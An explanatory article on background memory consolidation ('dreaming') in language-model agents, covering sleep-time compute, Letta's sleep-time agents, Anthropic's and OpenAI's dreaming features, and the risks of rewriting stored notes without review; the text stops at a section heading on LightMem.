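# Background memory consolidation in language-model agents

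## What background consolidation is

Background consolidation is the processing of an AI agent's stored memory between conversations or tasks, while no user is waiting for an answer. An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps using tools and stored information, such as a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests or a chatbot that keeps notes on its user. During consolidation, a language model typically rereads the agent's saved notes, merges those that repeat one another, corrects or deletes old ones, and sometimes adds conclusions that no single note contains. The agent starts its next conversation with the revised notes, usually without anyone having checked the changes one by one. OpenAI and Anthropic both call their versions "dreaming".

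### Why agents forget

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Any information a model is given for an answer, such as the user's question, the developer's instructions or the results of a web search, must reach it as tokens. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) calls all these tokens the context. The context has a maximum size and lasts only for a session, meaning one conversation or one run at a task. Conversations do not change the model itself, and each new session starts with an empty context except for any text that someone has arranged to load into it. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) imagines a debugging assistant that works on a large codebase for a week. Without memory, it relearns the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

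Systems work around this by storing text outside the model and giving some of it back later. The simplest text to store is the transcript, the unedited record of everything the user, the model and its tools wrote or did in a session. Transcripts grow long quickly, so many systems also keep a memory store of notes, files or database entries that later sessions can read. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced a tool for this in September 2025. It lets a Claude model create, read, edit and delete files in a folder that remains after the conversation ends.

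An agent with a large memory store has to search it, and will do so only if it has reason to expect something relevant there. A memory block needs no search because it is a short, editable piece of text that the system places in the agent's context every time. But *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an account of Anthropic's memory experiments by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, explains that this text uses tokens each time it loads, and that a wrong note in it reaches every session.

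Du writes the arrangement as a loop. At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*ₜ and picks an action *a*ₜ, using its goals and whatever it retrieves from its memory *M*ₜ. An update function *U* then produces the next state of the memory:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

Here *o*ₜ is feedback from the environment and *r*ₜ is any signal of success or failure. Besides appending a line, *U* may summarize, remove duplicates, settle contradictions or delete entries. Du warns that because memory and actions affect each other, one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

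### Notes taken live and notes revised later

In-session writing means saving memories while the conversation is still going on. Its weakness is that the agent has to predict what will be useful later. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) says Claude has to decide what is worth remembering "before it knows what's next". ChatGPT's first memory feature also worked this way. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it needed strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip, and it forgot whatever it had not written down.

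An experiment recounted by 机器之心 shows how badly the forecast can go. Anthropic gave Claude models a folder for notes and had them play the video game *Pokémon Red*. After about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files, with a separate one for each battle, item and character, and had earned one badge, the game's mark of progress. The newer Claude Fable 5 had nine files and four badges. Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so the difference in badges is weak evidence about the notes. It is more telling that Sonnet 3.7's notes kept going out of date as the game moved on, and that it spent more and more of its effort maintaining them. In one stretch of 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game. Better models evidently make better forecasts, which leaves less for consolidation to fix.

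A better forecast does not let an agent see more sessions, though. Du gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1. During the January 5 session, the agent has seen only one correction, too few to show a pattern. A process that reads all three sessions can write "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". The agent could write the same note on February 1, but only if it had saved the two earlier corrections and happened to retrieve them. When many agents work for one organization, there are even more sessions to read. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) lists recurring mistakes and preferences shared across a team among the things a single agent cannot see.

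Users have to wait while an agent files notes, so systems tend to save quickly and tidy up later. *MindMemOS* (2026), which describes a memory layer for agents, reports that fast incremental writing leaves redundant, overlapping, outdated and conflicting records, which its offline pass is meant to clean up. Most large systems therefore update memory both during work and offline. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, written for the software company Hatchery, reports that Claude, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the agents of the company Letta all make small edits during work and leave deeper reorganization for idle time.

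*Auto-Dreamer* (2026) gives the cleanest formal definition of the idle-time step. The process turns a memory bank *B* into a new bank *B*\*, while the agent, its search method and the format of its entries stay fixed. In Du's notation, the memory changes while no new input arrives and the agent takes no action. Consolidation can therefore draw on more past information than taking notes during a task can, but it still has to prepare for questions that nobody has asked yet.

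### Compaction and training

Compaction is one of two processes that resemble background consolidation. It happens within a session. When a conversation is about to outgrow the context window, the system summarizes the older turns and keeps the most recent ones unchanged so that the conversation can continue. Tech.co's *Claude Will Soon Be Able to ‘Dream,’ According to Anthropic* distinguishes compaction from dreaming by scope, since compaction is limited to one conversation with one agent and dreaming covers many.

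The boundary between background consolidation and compaction is not entirely firm. Anthropic excludes compaction from agent memory, according to 机器之心, but Kumar counts it as one way of forming memories. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes a single background process that runs both when a session ends and when the context is nearly full, so the same procedure serves as consolidation in the first case and something close to compaction in the second. Both consolidation and compaction can lose rare details when they summarize. Du gives the hypothetical example of an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day and keeps rolling summaries. On the first day, it is told never to call the production database directly. That instruction survives one round of compression but is gone by the third, and the agent calls the database. Du adds that users have reported similar failures in deployed assistants.

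Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text, whereas consolidation usually changes only text outside the model. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) nonetheless groups edits to an external database and updates to the model's parameters under one heading, "updating". The difference matters a good deal when someone has to correct a mistake, because a person can delete a line from a memory file but the weights contain no corresponding line to delete.

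### Five notes before and after

Suppose an assistant has saved five notes about one user over the spring of 2026:

1. March 3: "Is vegetarian."
2. March 19: "Doesn't eat meat."
3. May 6: "Pre-ordered the lamb for Friday's dinner."
4. May 20: "Going to Singapore in July. Wants a quiet hotel."
5. June 2: "Send invoices to the accountant until the audit is over."

On the night of August 1 a consolidation job replaces them with three:

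- "Mostly vegetarian, occasionally eats meat."
- "Went to Singapore in July. Prefers quiet hotels."
- "Send invoices to the accountant."

The new notes are shorter and no longer contradict one another. The change of tense is also useful. In OpenAI's example, a user who is back home in California after a July trip to Singapore asks for takeout that is still open tonight. Without the change of tense, the user gets a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore.

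Every line also contains a decision that the user never saw. Merging the first two notes is probably harmless, although some people who don't eat meat do eat fish. The lamb is harder to interpret, because the user may have changed diet or may have ordered for a guest. The job wrote a compromise between the two, which is a claim nobody made. The May 6 transcript might well settle the question, but the notes can't. For Singapore, the calendar shows that July is over but not that the trip took place, and the job turned a wish about one hotel into a standing preference. It also dropped the time limit from the last note, so the accountant will keep receiving invoices after the audit ends.

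These decisions aren't visible in the result, which is three plausible sentences in the same tone. Someone can reconstruct them only if the system keeps its original notes or transcripts. *Auto-Dreamer* keeps the raw sessions as evidence for the consolidating process, and The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that Claude's version builds a new store and leaves the original intact.

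### What starts a job, and what the job does

Three kinds of trigger are in use:

- **Schedule.** The job runs at set times, like the nightly one above. Anthropic describes Claude's dreaming as a scheduled process.
- **Idleness.** The job runs when the agent has had nothing to do for a while. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a memory system for agents, goes through nine maintenance stages in idle periods that its operator configures.
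- **Event.** Something in particular sets the job off, such as the end of a session in the Auton framework. A person's command can serve as well. In *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026) "dream" is simply the name of such a command, and the paper is careful to say that it implies no experience and no biological sleep.

The operations range from bookkeeping to something closer to writing new content. Bookkeeping may need only a counting rule. *ElephantBroker* stops automatically recalling a fact that it has recalled at least five times without any successful use, and promotes a fact to general knowledge once it has appeared in three or more sessions. Deletion can follow equally simple criteria, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* lists age, infrequent access and low informational value.

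Merging notes and resolving conflicts between them require judgment about what the notes mean. *MindMemOS* starts from recently added, unconsolidated records and groups each with existing memories about the same person or thing, so it doesn't have to compare every record with every other. A language model checks each cluster for problems. A further call to the model turns each confirmed problem into a plan, which may create a combined record, update or merge old ones, archive obsolete ones, or add links between records. The system applies the plan through its ordinary writing interface so that each record's history stays traceable.

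The most extensive consolidation jobs add new material to the memory store. They may infer a preference, extract a reusable procedure from repeated work, write a profile of a user, or reason through a document before anyone has asked about it. Letta's *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) calls this turning "raw context" into "learned context". The more material a job adds, the more work it can save the agent later, and the more of the store consists of sentences that no user wrote.

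### From reflection to dreaming

In 2023, Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, introduced a wide audience to the idea of an agent reviewing its own memories. Each character logged its observations with a time and an importance score, then reflected on them and planned. Du reports that when the researchers removed the reflection step, the characters fell into repetitive responses within 48 simulated hours. Reflection was part of the characters' ordinary loop rather than a separate process that ran between sessions.

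MemGPT (2023) borrowed its design from computer operating systems. It treated the context window as a small main memory backed by larger searchable stores, and the model called tools during the conversation to move text between them. Letta, which grew out of that work, later wrote that an agent could be slower and less reliable when it had to manage its memory while conversing, and that memories built up piece by piece could become disorganized.

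Two developments in April 2025 moved memory processing to the time between interactions. The paper *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) named the computation a model does on stored context before the next question arrives, as opposed to test-time compute, which it does while the user waits. Letta built the technique into its product. The same month, OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first version of dreaming, a background process that drew on past chats. It supplemented the memories ChatGPT had been saving during conversations since April 2024, and OpenAI concedes that this version was never good enough to use on its own.

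Anthropic announced dreaming for Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, on May 6, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). Two weeks later, it taught developers to use the feature at a London workshop, *Agents that remember* (2026). OpenAI's replacement system, designed for hundreds of millions of users, followed on June 4 and was called "Dreaming V3", according to the technology site Thurrott. The technique had gone from a simulated town to one of the most widely used AI products in a little over three years.

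Developers and researchers disagree about what an agent should do with its idle time. Some want it to work through stored material in advance so that it can answer later questions faster and with less computation. Others would use a memory manager, a separate agent or process that maintains another agent's notes. Those who take the comparison with sleep most literally would consolidate experience into the model's weights. The most cautious would keep the raw record intact, as Kumar urges, and review each rewrite before an agent relies on it.

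## The case for computing ahead of the question

Much of what a language model needs to answer a question, such as a codebase or a contract, exists before anyone asks the question. *Sleep-time Compute*, by Kevin Lin, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, therefore proposes that the model do the reasoning that different questions share in advance, when it would otherwise sit idle. In April 2025, the standard way to get a better answer was to let the model reason for longer after the question arrived. The user could wait several minutes, and one query could cost tens of dollars. A model given five questions about the same contract also worked through the contract five times.

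### Dividing the prompt

The method treats a prompt as two parts, a context *c* that exists early and a query *q* that arrives late. Ordinary inference takes both at once:

*T*<sub>B</sub>(*q*, *c*) → *a*

Here *T* is whatever method the model uses to reason, *B* is its budget of reasoning tokens and *a* is the answer. Sleep-time compute adds an earlier step, which has only the context to work with:

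*S*(*c*) → *c*′

The new context *c*′ contains conclusions that the model has drawn from *c*. When the query comes, the model reads *c*′ in place of *c* and answers with a much smaller budget *b*:

*T*<sub>b</sub>(*q*, *c*′) → *a*

One of the paper's school-level word problems makes a good example. Isabella and Pavel have 199 minutes to walk to a grocery store. They need 19 minutes to reach a library and another 11 to reach a park. Getting from there to a mall takes twice as long as they have walked so far. With nothing else to go on, a model could write these notes:

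- Time to the park: 19 + 11 = 30 minutes.
- Park to mall: 2 × 30 = 60 minutes.
- Time to the mall: 30 + 60 = 90 minutes.
- Time left on reaching the mall: 199 − 90 = 109 minutes.

The user then asks a question that contains a new fact. How much longer do they have if they wasted 48 minutes getting coffee before the walk? The model has only one step left, 109 − 48 = 61. Without the notes, it would do all five steps while the user waited.

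The notes help even though nobody could have guessed that the question would involve coffee. A model that predicted the question "How much time is left?" and stored 109 as its final answer would have been wrong, but 109 is still useful as an intermediate result. Lin's team checked that the questions in their tests could not just be guessed. They gave models only the context and had them answer the question that seemed most likely to follow. These models did far worse than models that prepared notes and were then given the real question.

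In harder problems, most of the difficulty can lie in work that a model can do before it sees the question. In one competition problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2024 let Bob force a win. A model with spare time can work out from the rules alone that Bob wins when the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by five. Once it has the question, it only needs to count those stack sizes to get the answer, 809.

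### Rewriting by prompt

In principle, *S* can be any technique for making a model reason longer. Lin's team used a prompt and two software functions, with no extra training. The first function, `rethink_memory`, replaces the current context with new text written by the model. The model can call it up to ten times, adding conclusions each time, and then calls the second function to stop. In the prompt, the team told the model to draw every logical conclusion and plausible hypothesis it could. For the competition problems, they also told it that the rest of the problem would come later, and that it should predict how the problem might continue and compute useful results now.

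A second set of prompts controls how much work the model does after it receives the question. The tersest prompt tells the model to rely on its notes, not to recompute anything in them, and to answer in one sentence. The most thorough tells it to explain each step and recompute any number it takes from the notes.

Overwriting has a drawback that is hard to see in word problems. Because *c*′ replaces *c*, any detail the model drops during the rewrite is missing when the question comes. The prompt also includes an instruction to replace old facts with the most likely new ones when the model is uncertain. This is fairly safe for a puzzle whose facts are all true and consistent, but it could easily reduce a person's notes about meals to "mostly vegetarian".

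### The mathematics results

Lin's team made their test sets by cutting existing problems in two. The last statement, usually the question, became the query, and everything before it became the context. Stateful GSM-Symbolic comes from a collection of school word problems, with 5,000 at an easier level and 2,500 at a harder one. Stateful AIME has 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The researchers rearranged by hand a few problems in which the question came earlier. They also removed the code for diagrams, since it could give away lengths the solver was supposed to find. A few AIME problems are only one statement long, so their context is empty and a model has nothing to prepare.

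The team tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the word problems. For AIME, it used OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. The team picked models that did badly on each set with little reasoning and better with more, because those are the cases where there is waiting time to save.

On both sets, models with prepared notes matched the baseline's accuracy using about a fifth of the test-time compute. This figure includes only the tokens a model produces after the question arrives, not those it produces during idle time, so total compute falls only if enough questions use the same notes.

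More preparation helped further. For the word problems, the researchers had a model write several versions of *c*′ in parallel, then gave the model all of them at question time. For AIME, they raised the reasoning effort that o1 and o3-mini spent on the notes. In the best of many settings, accuracy rose by 13% on the word problems and 18% on AIME at similar test-time budgets. The largest gains on the word problems came at the harder level and with the stronger model, which fits the idea that a complicated context leaves more to work out in advance.

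Sleep-time compute also generally beat writing several answers to the question with the same number of test-time tokens. With sleep-time compute, the model wrote one answer from prepared notes. The baseline model wrote *k* answers and scored a point if any of them was right, which is generous because a real system would still have to pick out the correct one.

There were exceptions:

- **A strong reasoning model.** The gains for o1 on AIME were limited.
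- **Large budgets.** When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could reason at length after seeing a word problem's question, the baseline came out slightly ahead. Lin's team suspect that notes written for many possible questions distract from the one that arrives. The prompts may contribute too, since the most thorough one has the model redo the arithmetic it did in advance.
- **Too many drafts.** Five parallel drafts generally did better than ten.

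All these models are now old. A current model can solve a school word problem with very little reasoning, so there is less waiting to remove, and the fivefold reduction is a poor guide to how much a 2026 system would gain on the same problems. Current models still take a long time on harder work. The large-budget result is more worrying for the method because it suggests that preparation substitutes for later thinking and adds little once a model has time to think.

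### A test on software

Lin's team also tested the method on a programming benchmark they called SWE-Features. It has 33 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from two open-source projects, with 18 from the coding assistant Aider and 15 from the image-generation program ComfyUI. Each adds a new feature and changes at least three files. During idle time, the agent read related pull requests, explored the code and summarized what it had learned, and then it received a description of the feature to build. The baseline agent got the same related pull requests only when it received the task.

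Preparation cut test-time tokens by a factor of up to about 1.5 at low budgets, but the agent without preparation did better at high budgets. It found a similar share of the files that needed changing and edited fewer files that didn't. The prepared agent had looked at more of the codebase and tended to edit more of it.

This is closer to real work than a puzzle is, but the evidence is thin. The score compares the files the agent modified with those the human programmer modified, so a broken feature in the right files gets full marks. The preparation is also somewhat artificial, because a programmer's assistant cannot study changes that nobody has made yet. In the paper's example, the agent prepares for ComfyUI's pull request 931 by studying pull request 5293, which came much later. The comparison between the two agents is still fair, since both see the same material.

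### Are split problems like real use?

One objection is that a mathematics problem split into context and question is unlike what an assistant handles. The problem's context is short, true, complete and unchanging, and nearly every sentence in it bears on the one question to come. An assistant's memory store is long, partly out of date and mostly irrelevant to whatever its user asks next. Lin's team concede part of this, writing that real interactions have many rounds, that the context changes between them and that idle periods range from a pause in typing to days of inactivity. They also found that the method works best when the context makes the question predictable.

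Later work has tested sleep-time compute in other settings, with mixed results. *IdleSpec* (2026) tested it during agent tasks, while the agent waited for a web search or a program to finish. The tasks came from GAIA, which has 165 assistant problems at three difficulty levels, and from FRAMES, from which the researchers used 50 questions that each require several searches. Sleep-time compute improved accuracy by almost nothing with two newer models and lowered it with a third. The table gives average accuracy across the three GAIA levels and FRAMES, in percent.

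| Model | No idle computation | Sleep-time compute | Plans for success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.9 | 31.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.2 | 29.4 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5 | 50.1 | 55.6 |

The researchers attribute this to the model writing notes about results it had not seen yet, inventing some of the details, and then reasoning from them. The harm was greatest for small models. In their own method, shown in the last column, the agent uses the wait to draft next steps in case the tool returns something useful and different approaches in case it doesn't. It keeps drafting until the result arrives and then treats the drafts as suggestions. When the researchers forced the agent to follow the drafts, Qwen's accuracy on FRAMES fell from 65.3% to 57.3%.

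On 22 machine-learning competitions, where programs can run for hours, sleep-time compute raised the share of entries that beat the median from about 40% to 59%, as much as the two-plan method did. But the agent using it won no more medals than the agent that waited, and one fewer gold.

The *IdleSpec* comparison is a weaker test of Lin's method than it looks. The *IdleSpec* team ran the rival method with simple prompts of their own, and the unknown was a tool's output, whereas Lin's team had worked with a user's question about known material. The *IdleSpec* results also support the broader idea of computing ahead. On GAIA's middle level, Qwen reached 31.8% accuracy with about 6,000 test-time tokens when it planned during the wait, and 32.2% with about 12,200 when it planned only after each result arrived. Moving the work into idle time evidently succeeded there, provided the model did not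 commit to one guess about what the tool would return.

Conversation is a better match for what Lin's team had in mind. In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that predicts what its user will want next and looks it up between turns. It scores each predicted need on relevance to the user, how little information it already has, how much a search would add, and timing. It researches only the needs that pass a threshold. In one scenario, an analyst asks how much her employer adds to her retirement savings, and the natural follow-up is how to enroll.

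Across 200 simulated conversations, this assistant covered everything the user needed in an average of 6.9 turns, 14.8% fewer than the 8.1 needed by one that waited to be asked. A third version, which did background research without predicting anything, needed 8.0 turns, so nearly all of the reduction in turns came from the predictions. The share of claims unsupported by the facts also fell, from 13.2% for the assistant that waited to 9.5% for the one that predicted.

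Users' needs were easier to predict in the simulation than they are in real life. The researchers wrote each scenario as a chain of needs, marked which ones follow naturally from earlier ones, and required many scenarios to contain enough of these links. One language model played the user and another judged the answers. Hu and colleagues call the result controlled evidence and say it is no guarantee for real assistants. The result does answer the narrow form of the objection, because it shows that preparation can help with something other than mathematics. It is still unknown how often real users are that predictable.

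The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of Lin's results than on the mechanism. There is little reason to expect a fivefold saving from an assistant that prepares for whatever its user might bring up tomorrow. Answering questions about a fixed manual or a stable codebase is much closer to the original experiment.

### ChatGPT Pulse

In September 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse, which does research before the user asks for it, to Pro subscribers on mobile. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), ChatGPT went through a subscriber's memory, past chats and feedback each night, researched topics that seemed relevant, and delivered a set of short illustrated summaries the next morning. For example, a subscriber who had asked about an urban garden and was known to love tomatoes might receive advice on the best variety for the space.

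Pulse relied more on guesswork than Lin's method does. Notes on a contract can help with many questions, but an article about tomatoes doesn't help a reader who has given up gardening. OpenAI warned at launch that users might get tips for projects they had already finished. In an early trial with college students, many started to find Pulse useful once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see.

Pulse lasted less than a year. OpenAI gave subscribers 14 days' notice on a help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, and directed them to scheduled tasks, which ChatGPT carries out at a set time. The company said it had learned that proactive features are most useful when they are personal, lead to action and let the user steer. Bonifacic (2026) reported on the new page for these tasks on June 17, in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, and admitted never having thought to ask ChatGPT to do something in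 the future. By late August, free users could keep three tasks active, and Plus and Pro subscribers could have ChatGPT act when an email arrived, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.

A scheduled task avoids much of the prediction problem because the user states the request in advance. The assistant still has to guess in some cases, such as when a user asks for a daily briefing based on past chats. OpenAI's explanation contains no usage figures, so the retirement is only modest evidence that people did not want an assistant to choose their topics, though it fits what the students reported.

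### Practicing on yesterday's tasks

Agents can also practice while idle. Liu, He and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the AI company StepFun proposed Sleep-Time Evolving in response to earlier work on sleep-time compute. They say that precomputing answers is mostly limited to mathematics and generalizes poorly to agents that use tools in changing environments.

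Liu and colleagues' agent records what happens as it works with its user during the day. At night, it uses those records to model the kinds of task, tool and situation that the user encounters, and builds practice tasks whose results a program can check. It then trains on them by reinforcement learning, trying each task many times and strengthening whatever led to success. The researchers report that in simulations covering several days, the agent succeeded at more of the next day's tasks, needed less interaction to finish them and carried some of the improvement over to related work.

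Practice needs a weaker prediction than precomputing an answer, because the agent has to assume only that tomorrow's tasks will resemble today's. That is a safe assumption when the user files the same report every Friday. But what the agent learns goes into the model's weights, which a user cannot read as they could read *c*′. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) likewise used idle time to move recent context into weights in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, and saw the largest gains on problems that need deeper reasoning.

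A similar routine can work without changing the model's weights. skills.sh's *SkillOpt-Sleep* describes an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that reviews a user's past sessions, reruns recurring tasks, and writes what it learns into text files that the agent reads in later sessions. By default, it keeps a change only if the change raises the agent's score on tasks set aside for testing. The files in use stay the same until the user adopts the new version, unless the user has turned on automatic adoption. Lin's procedure doesn't test changes this way, and its notes go into use as soon as the model stops rewriting them.

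## The case for a separate memory manager

An agent that keeps its own notes has to maintain them as well as do its task, and its user usually cares only about the task. A coding assistant halfway through a repair has little reason to stop and compare today's notes with last month's. Letta and Anthropic use a separate memory manager to maintain the notes in the background while the working agent continues its task.

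Mahes, a product manager at Anthropic, gave the fullest argument for a separate memory manager in *memory and dreaming for self learning agents*, while introducing dreaming to developers. The main reason was that an agent sees only its own task, while a manager can read the transcripts of many agents. Mahes also argued that agents work better with one clear objective, and that background work doesn't delay the task. Because nobody is waiting for the manager, it can use a slower, stronger model and reread the material as often as it needs to.

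The launch demonstration used agents that investigate alerts from a company's servers. When an alert repeated a couple of minutes later, the second agent found the first one's notes and didn't have to start from scratch. That required only a shared store. A dreaming job then read seven days of sessions and found that several had started exactly 60 seconds after a spike in processor use on another system, a pattern no single agent had noticed. It inferred that some software might be retrying failed requests and making the original problem worse, and left a note about this for later agents. It also merged five duplicate notes, removed an outdated one and marked another as checked against the transcripts.

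The 60-second gap shows why scope is Mahes's strongest reason. A better model would not have helped any of those agents, because the evidence was in the other agents' transcripts. The claim about clear objectives is plausible, but Mahes supported it only with Anthropic's general experience and gave no figures.

### Letta's sleep-time agents

When a developer turns on `enable_sleeptime`, Letta creates two agents that share the same memory blocks. The primary agent talks to the user, while the sleep-time agent maintains the blocks and never needs to talk to the user.

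Letta's *Sleep-time agents* divides the tools between a primary agent and a sleep-time agent. The primary agent can search past conversations and an archive of saved memories. It can also send messages and call any other tools the developer provides (Letta, 2025). The sleep-time agent has the tools for editing the shared blocks.

Suppose a user asks a question and mentions in passing that she has moved from Leeds to Bristol. The primary agent answers the question. After every five steps the primary agent takes, Letta calls the sleep-time agent with the new messages. The sleep-time agent finds the remark about Bristol and edits the block that describes the user. From then on, the primary agent has her new city in its context.

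Letta's open-source code from 2025 gives the sleep-time agent four tools for this:

- `memory_insert` adds text at a chosen line of a block.
- `memory_replace` swaps one exact passage for another.
- `memory_rethink` rewrites the whole block.
- `memory_finish_edits` ends the job.

An insertion leaves the existing text in a memory block unchanged, whereas a full rewrite can change or drop anything in the block, including facts unrelated to the new messages. Each block also has a character limit, so once it is full, the agent has to cut something to make room.

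Developers can change the five-step interval, but Letta recommends keeping it at around five or ten because more frequent runs use a lot of tokens and bring diminishing returns. The trigger depends on the primary agent's step count, not on whether the user has left, so a "sleep-time" agent may well run during a conversation. The delay is mostly harmless to the primary agent, which still has the remark about Bristol in its context, but another agent that shares the block will keep using Leeds until the sleep-time agent has run.

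With the default tools, only one of the two agents can write to memory blocks, so their writes cannot collide. Collisions are possible if a developer attaches several sleep-time agents to one primary agent, shares a block among many agents, or changes a block directly through Letta's programming interface. Letta's guide to sleep-time agents gives no rule for simultaneous writes. Judging by how the tools work, two insertions could both survive, and a replacement would fail if another writer had already changed the passage it was meant to replace. Two full rewrites are more dangerous because both start from the same old text, so the one that finishes last can erase the other's changes.

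In June 2026, Letta still described sleep-time agents as experimental and possibly unstable. Its newer product, Letta Code, applies the same idea, using background "memory subagents" to improve an agent's prompts and skills as well as its stored context. Users can also view and change the memory.

Xiaomi's MiMo divides the work slightly differently. According to Huang, its main agent can read the structured memory but can write only to a scratchpad, and a background process does the rest. Huang argues that an agent free to rewrite its own memory mixes its task with record-keeping. The scratchpad also closes the gap in the Bristol example, since the agent can record a fact immediately without changing the edited notes.

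### Dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

Claude's memory stores are folders of text files. A developer attaches a store when a session starts, and the agent reads and writes it with the same tools it uses for any other file. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how a job later cleans up these in-session writes:

1. The developer chooses one existing memory store, between 1 and 100 past transcripts, and the Claude model that will do the work.
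2. The system copies the store. Everything that follows happens in the copy.
3. A coordinating agent starts one sub-agent for each transcript. According to A2X, whose notes come from Anthropic's workshop on the feature, each sub-agent checks facts and adds details such as dates and identifiers.
4. The job merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights drawn from the transcripts.
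5. After anything from a few minutes to a few hours, the developer gets a complete new store.

The developer can add general instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. Instructions to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, because the job writes a new synthesis instead of editing line by line. The developer has to make such changes by hand in the finished store.

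A separate memory manager's main advantage over a job that reads only notes is its access to the transcripts. In the example of the five notes, the notes alone don't show whether the lamb was for a guest.

机器之心 recounts an Anthropic experiment that tested whether dreaming could use a transcript to correct a note Claude had made while playing *Pokémon Red*. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from its western entrance to its eastern exit. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road they came from. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark and wrote down that it stood east of the mountain, when it was to the west. When Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, marked Mt. Moon as done, and walked off the ledge.

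When the researchers ran dreaming on the folder containing this mistake, Claude compared the notes with the transcript and corrected the error. With the new notes, it walked straight back to the mountain and reached the next city. With the old notes, it fell back to the earlier road three times, wrote that it should stop, and never arrived. This single episode is weak evidence of how often dreaming catches such errors. But Claude needed the transcript to catch this one, because nothing in the notes indicated that the building was on the wrong side.

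A transcript can confirm only what the agent observed. In the same game, the navigation tool did not show the drop at the ledge, and Claude blamed its fall on walking too far west. A manager reading that session would see the same incomplete tool output and would have to infer the ledge from the repeated falls.

### Who adopts the new store

According to Anthropic's launch post, developers could either let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first. Mahes described the result as a diff, or list of changes, that a developer could apply immediately or check by hand. By November 2026, Anthropic was describing the result as a complete, separate store, which the developer reviews and then attaches to future sessions or discards. Since the job never modifies the original store, an automatic update in practice means that the developer's own software attaches the new one before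 anyone has read it.

A developer can review the job's work in some detail by watching what it reads and writes as it runs, or by reading its transcript afterward. But the argument for reviewing every rewrite depends largely on whether people will read hundreds of rewritten notes.

Working on a copy protects the original store, but other agents may keep saving notes to the original while the job runs. If a job copies the store soon after midnight and finishes at three, a developer who then switches to the new store could leave out the notes saved in between. Sessions already under way will also keep writing to the old store, because developers can attach a store only when a session begins. Attaching both stores keeps the newer notes available but brings back the duplicates that the job removed.

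The original store survives only as long as the developer keeps it. When a store is filling up, Anthropic's *Using agent memory* recommends running a dream, moving sessions to the new store, and then archiving or deleting the old one. Archiving keeps a readable copy, while deletion removes the store's memories and their version history. As long as a store exists, Anthropic saves a version for every change and keeps it for at least 30 days, or longer for recent versions of notes still in use.

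Dreaming was still a research preview in November 2026, six months after its launch. It ran on ten Claude models, from Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5.2. The limit on transcripts per job hadn't changed. jc-aiwiki's *agents that remember managed agents memory stores dreaming*, another set of workshop notes, put it at about 100 at launch and reported that Anthropic was working to raise it. An organization with thousands of sessions a day would therefore need many jobs to process them all, each covering only part of the day's sessions.

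### Anthropic's four layers

A manager has to decide where a piece of information belongs as well as what it should say. Anthropic distinguishes four layers of memory:

- Transcripts hold the original record of a session, which an agent can search when it needs to check what happened.
- Notes hold the observations, rules and plans that an agent thought worth saving.
- Linked pages, which Anthropic calls a wiki, gather what is known about a subject and point to related notes.
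- Preloaded text is a short passage that every session receives at the start.

*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean account by 박정환, points out that a higher layer can hold a brief description and the place to find the rest, without repeating the layers below. In the dinner example, the preloaded text could then read "Diet: see food page" instead of the invented compromise "mostly vegetarian". The food page could record two statements in March about not eating meat and one lamb order in May, with a link to the May transcript. An agent booking a restaurant would follow the link, while an agent fixing a spreadsheet would read only a few tokens about diet.

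Dreaming moves information between these layers. It checks notes against transcripts, builds pages out of notes, and picks the few lines to include in every session. Much of its work in the top layer is keeping the text short by moving details to lower layers and leaving links to them. According to 机器之心, Claude Code's automatic memory enforces this by loading only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the others. The model also follows long instruction files less closely, according to Claude Code's documentation.

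Linked pages take the most work. Anthropic built a set from about 350,000 internal files (420 million tokens) belonging to Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. Agents running Claude Opus 5 worked through the files over as many as 128 sessions. They wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the source files. The agents coordinated through a shared log, and each session started where the previous one had stopped. Answers drawn from the pages improved with more sessions.

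The same method can also produce a poor map. For another task, Claude turned ten documents totaling 115 kilobytes into 68 pages totaling 203 kilobytes. An agent might still find the links useful, but it would have less to read if it read the original documents instead.

### LightMem's offline update

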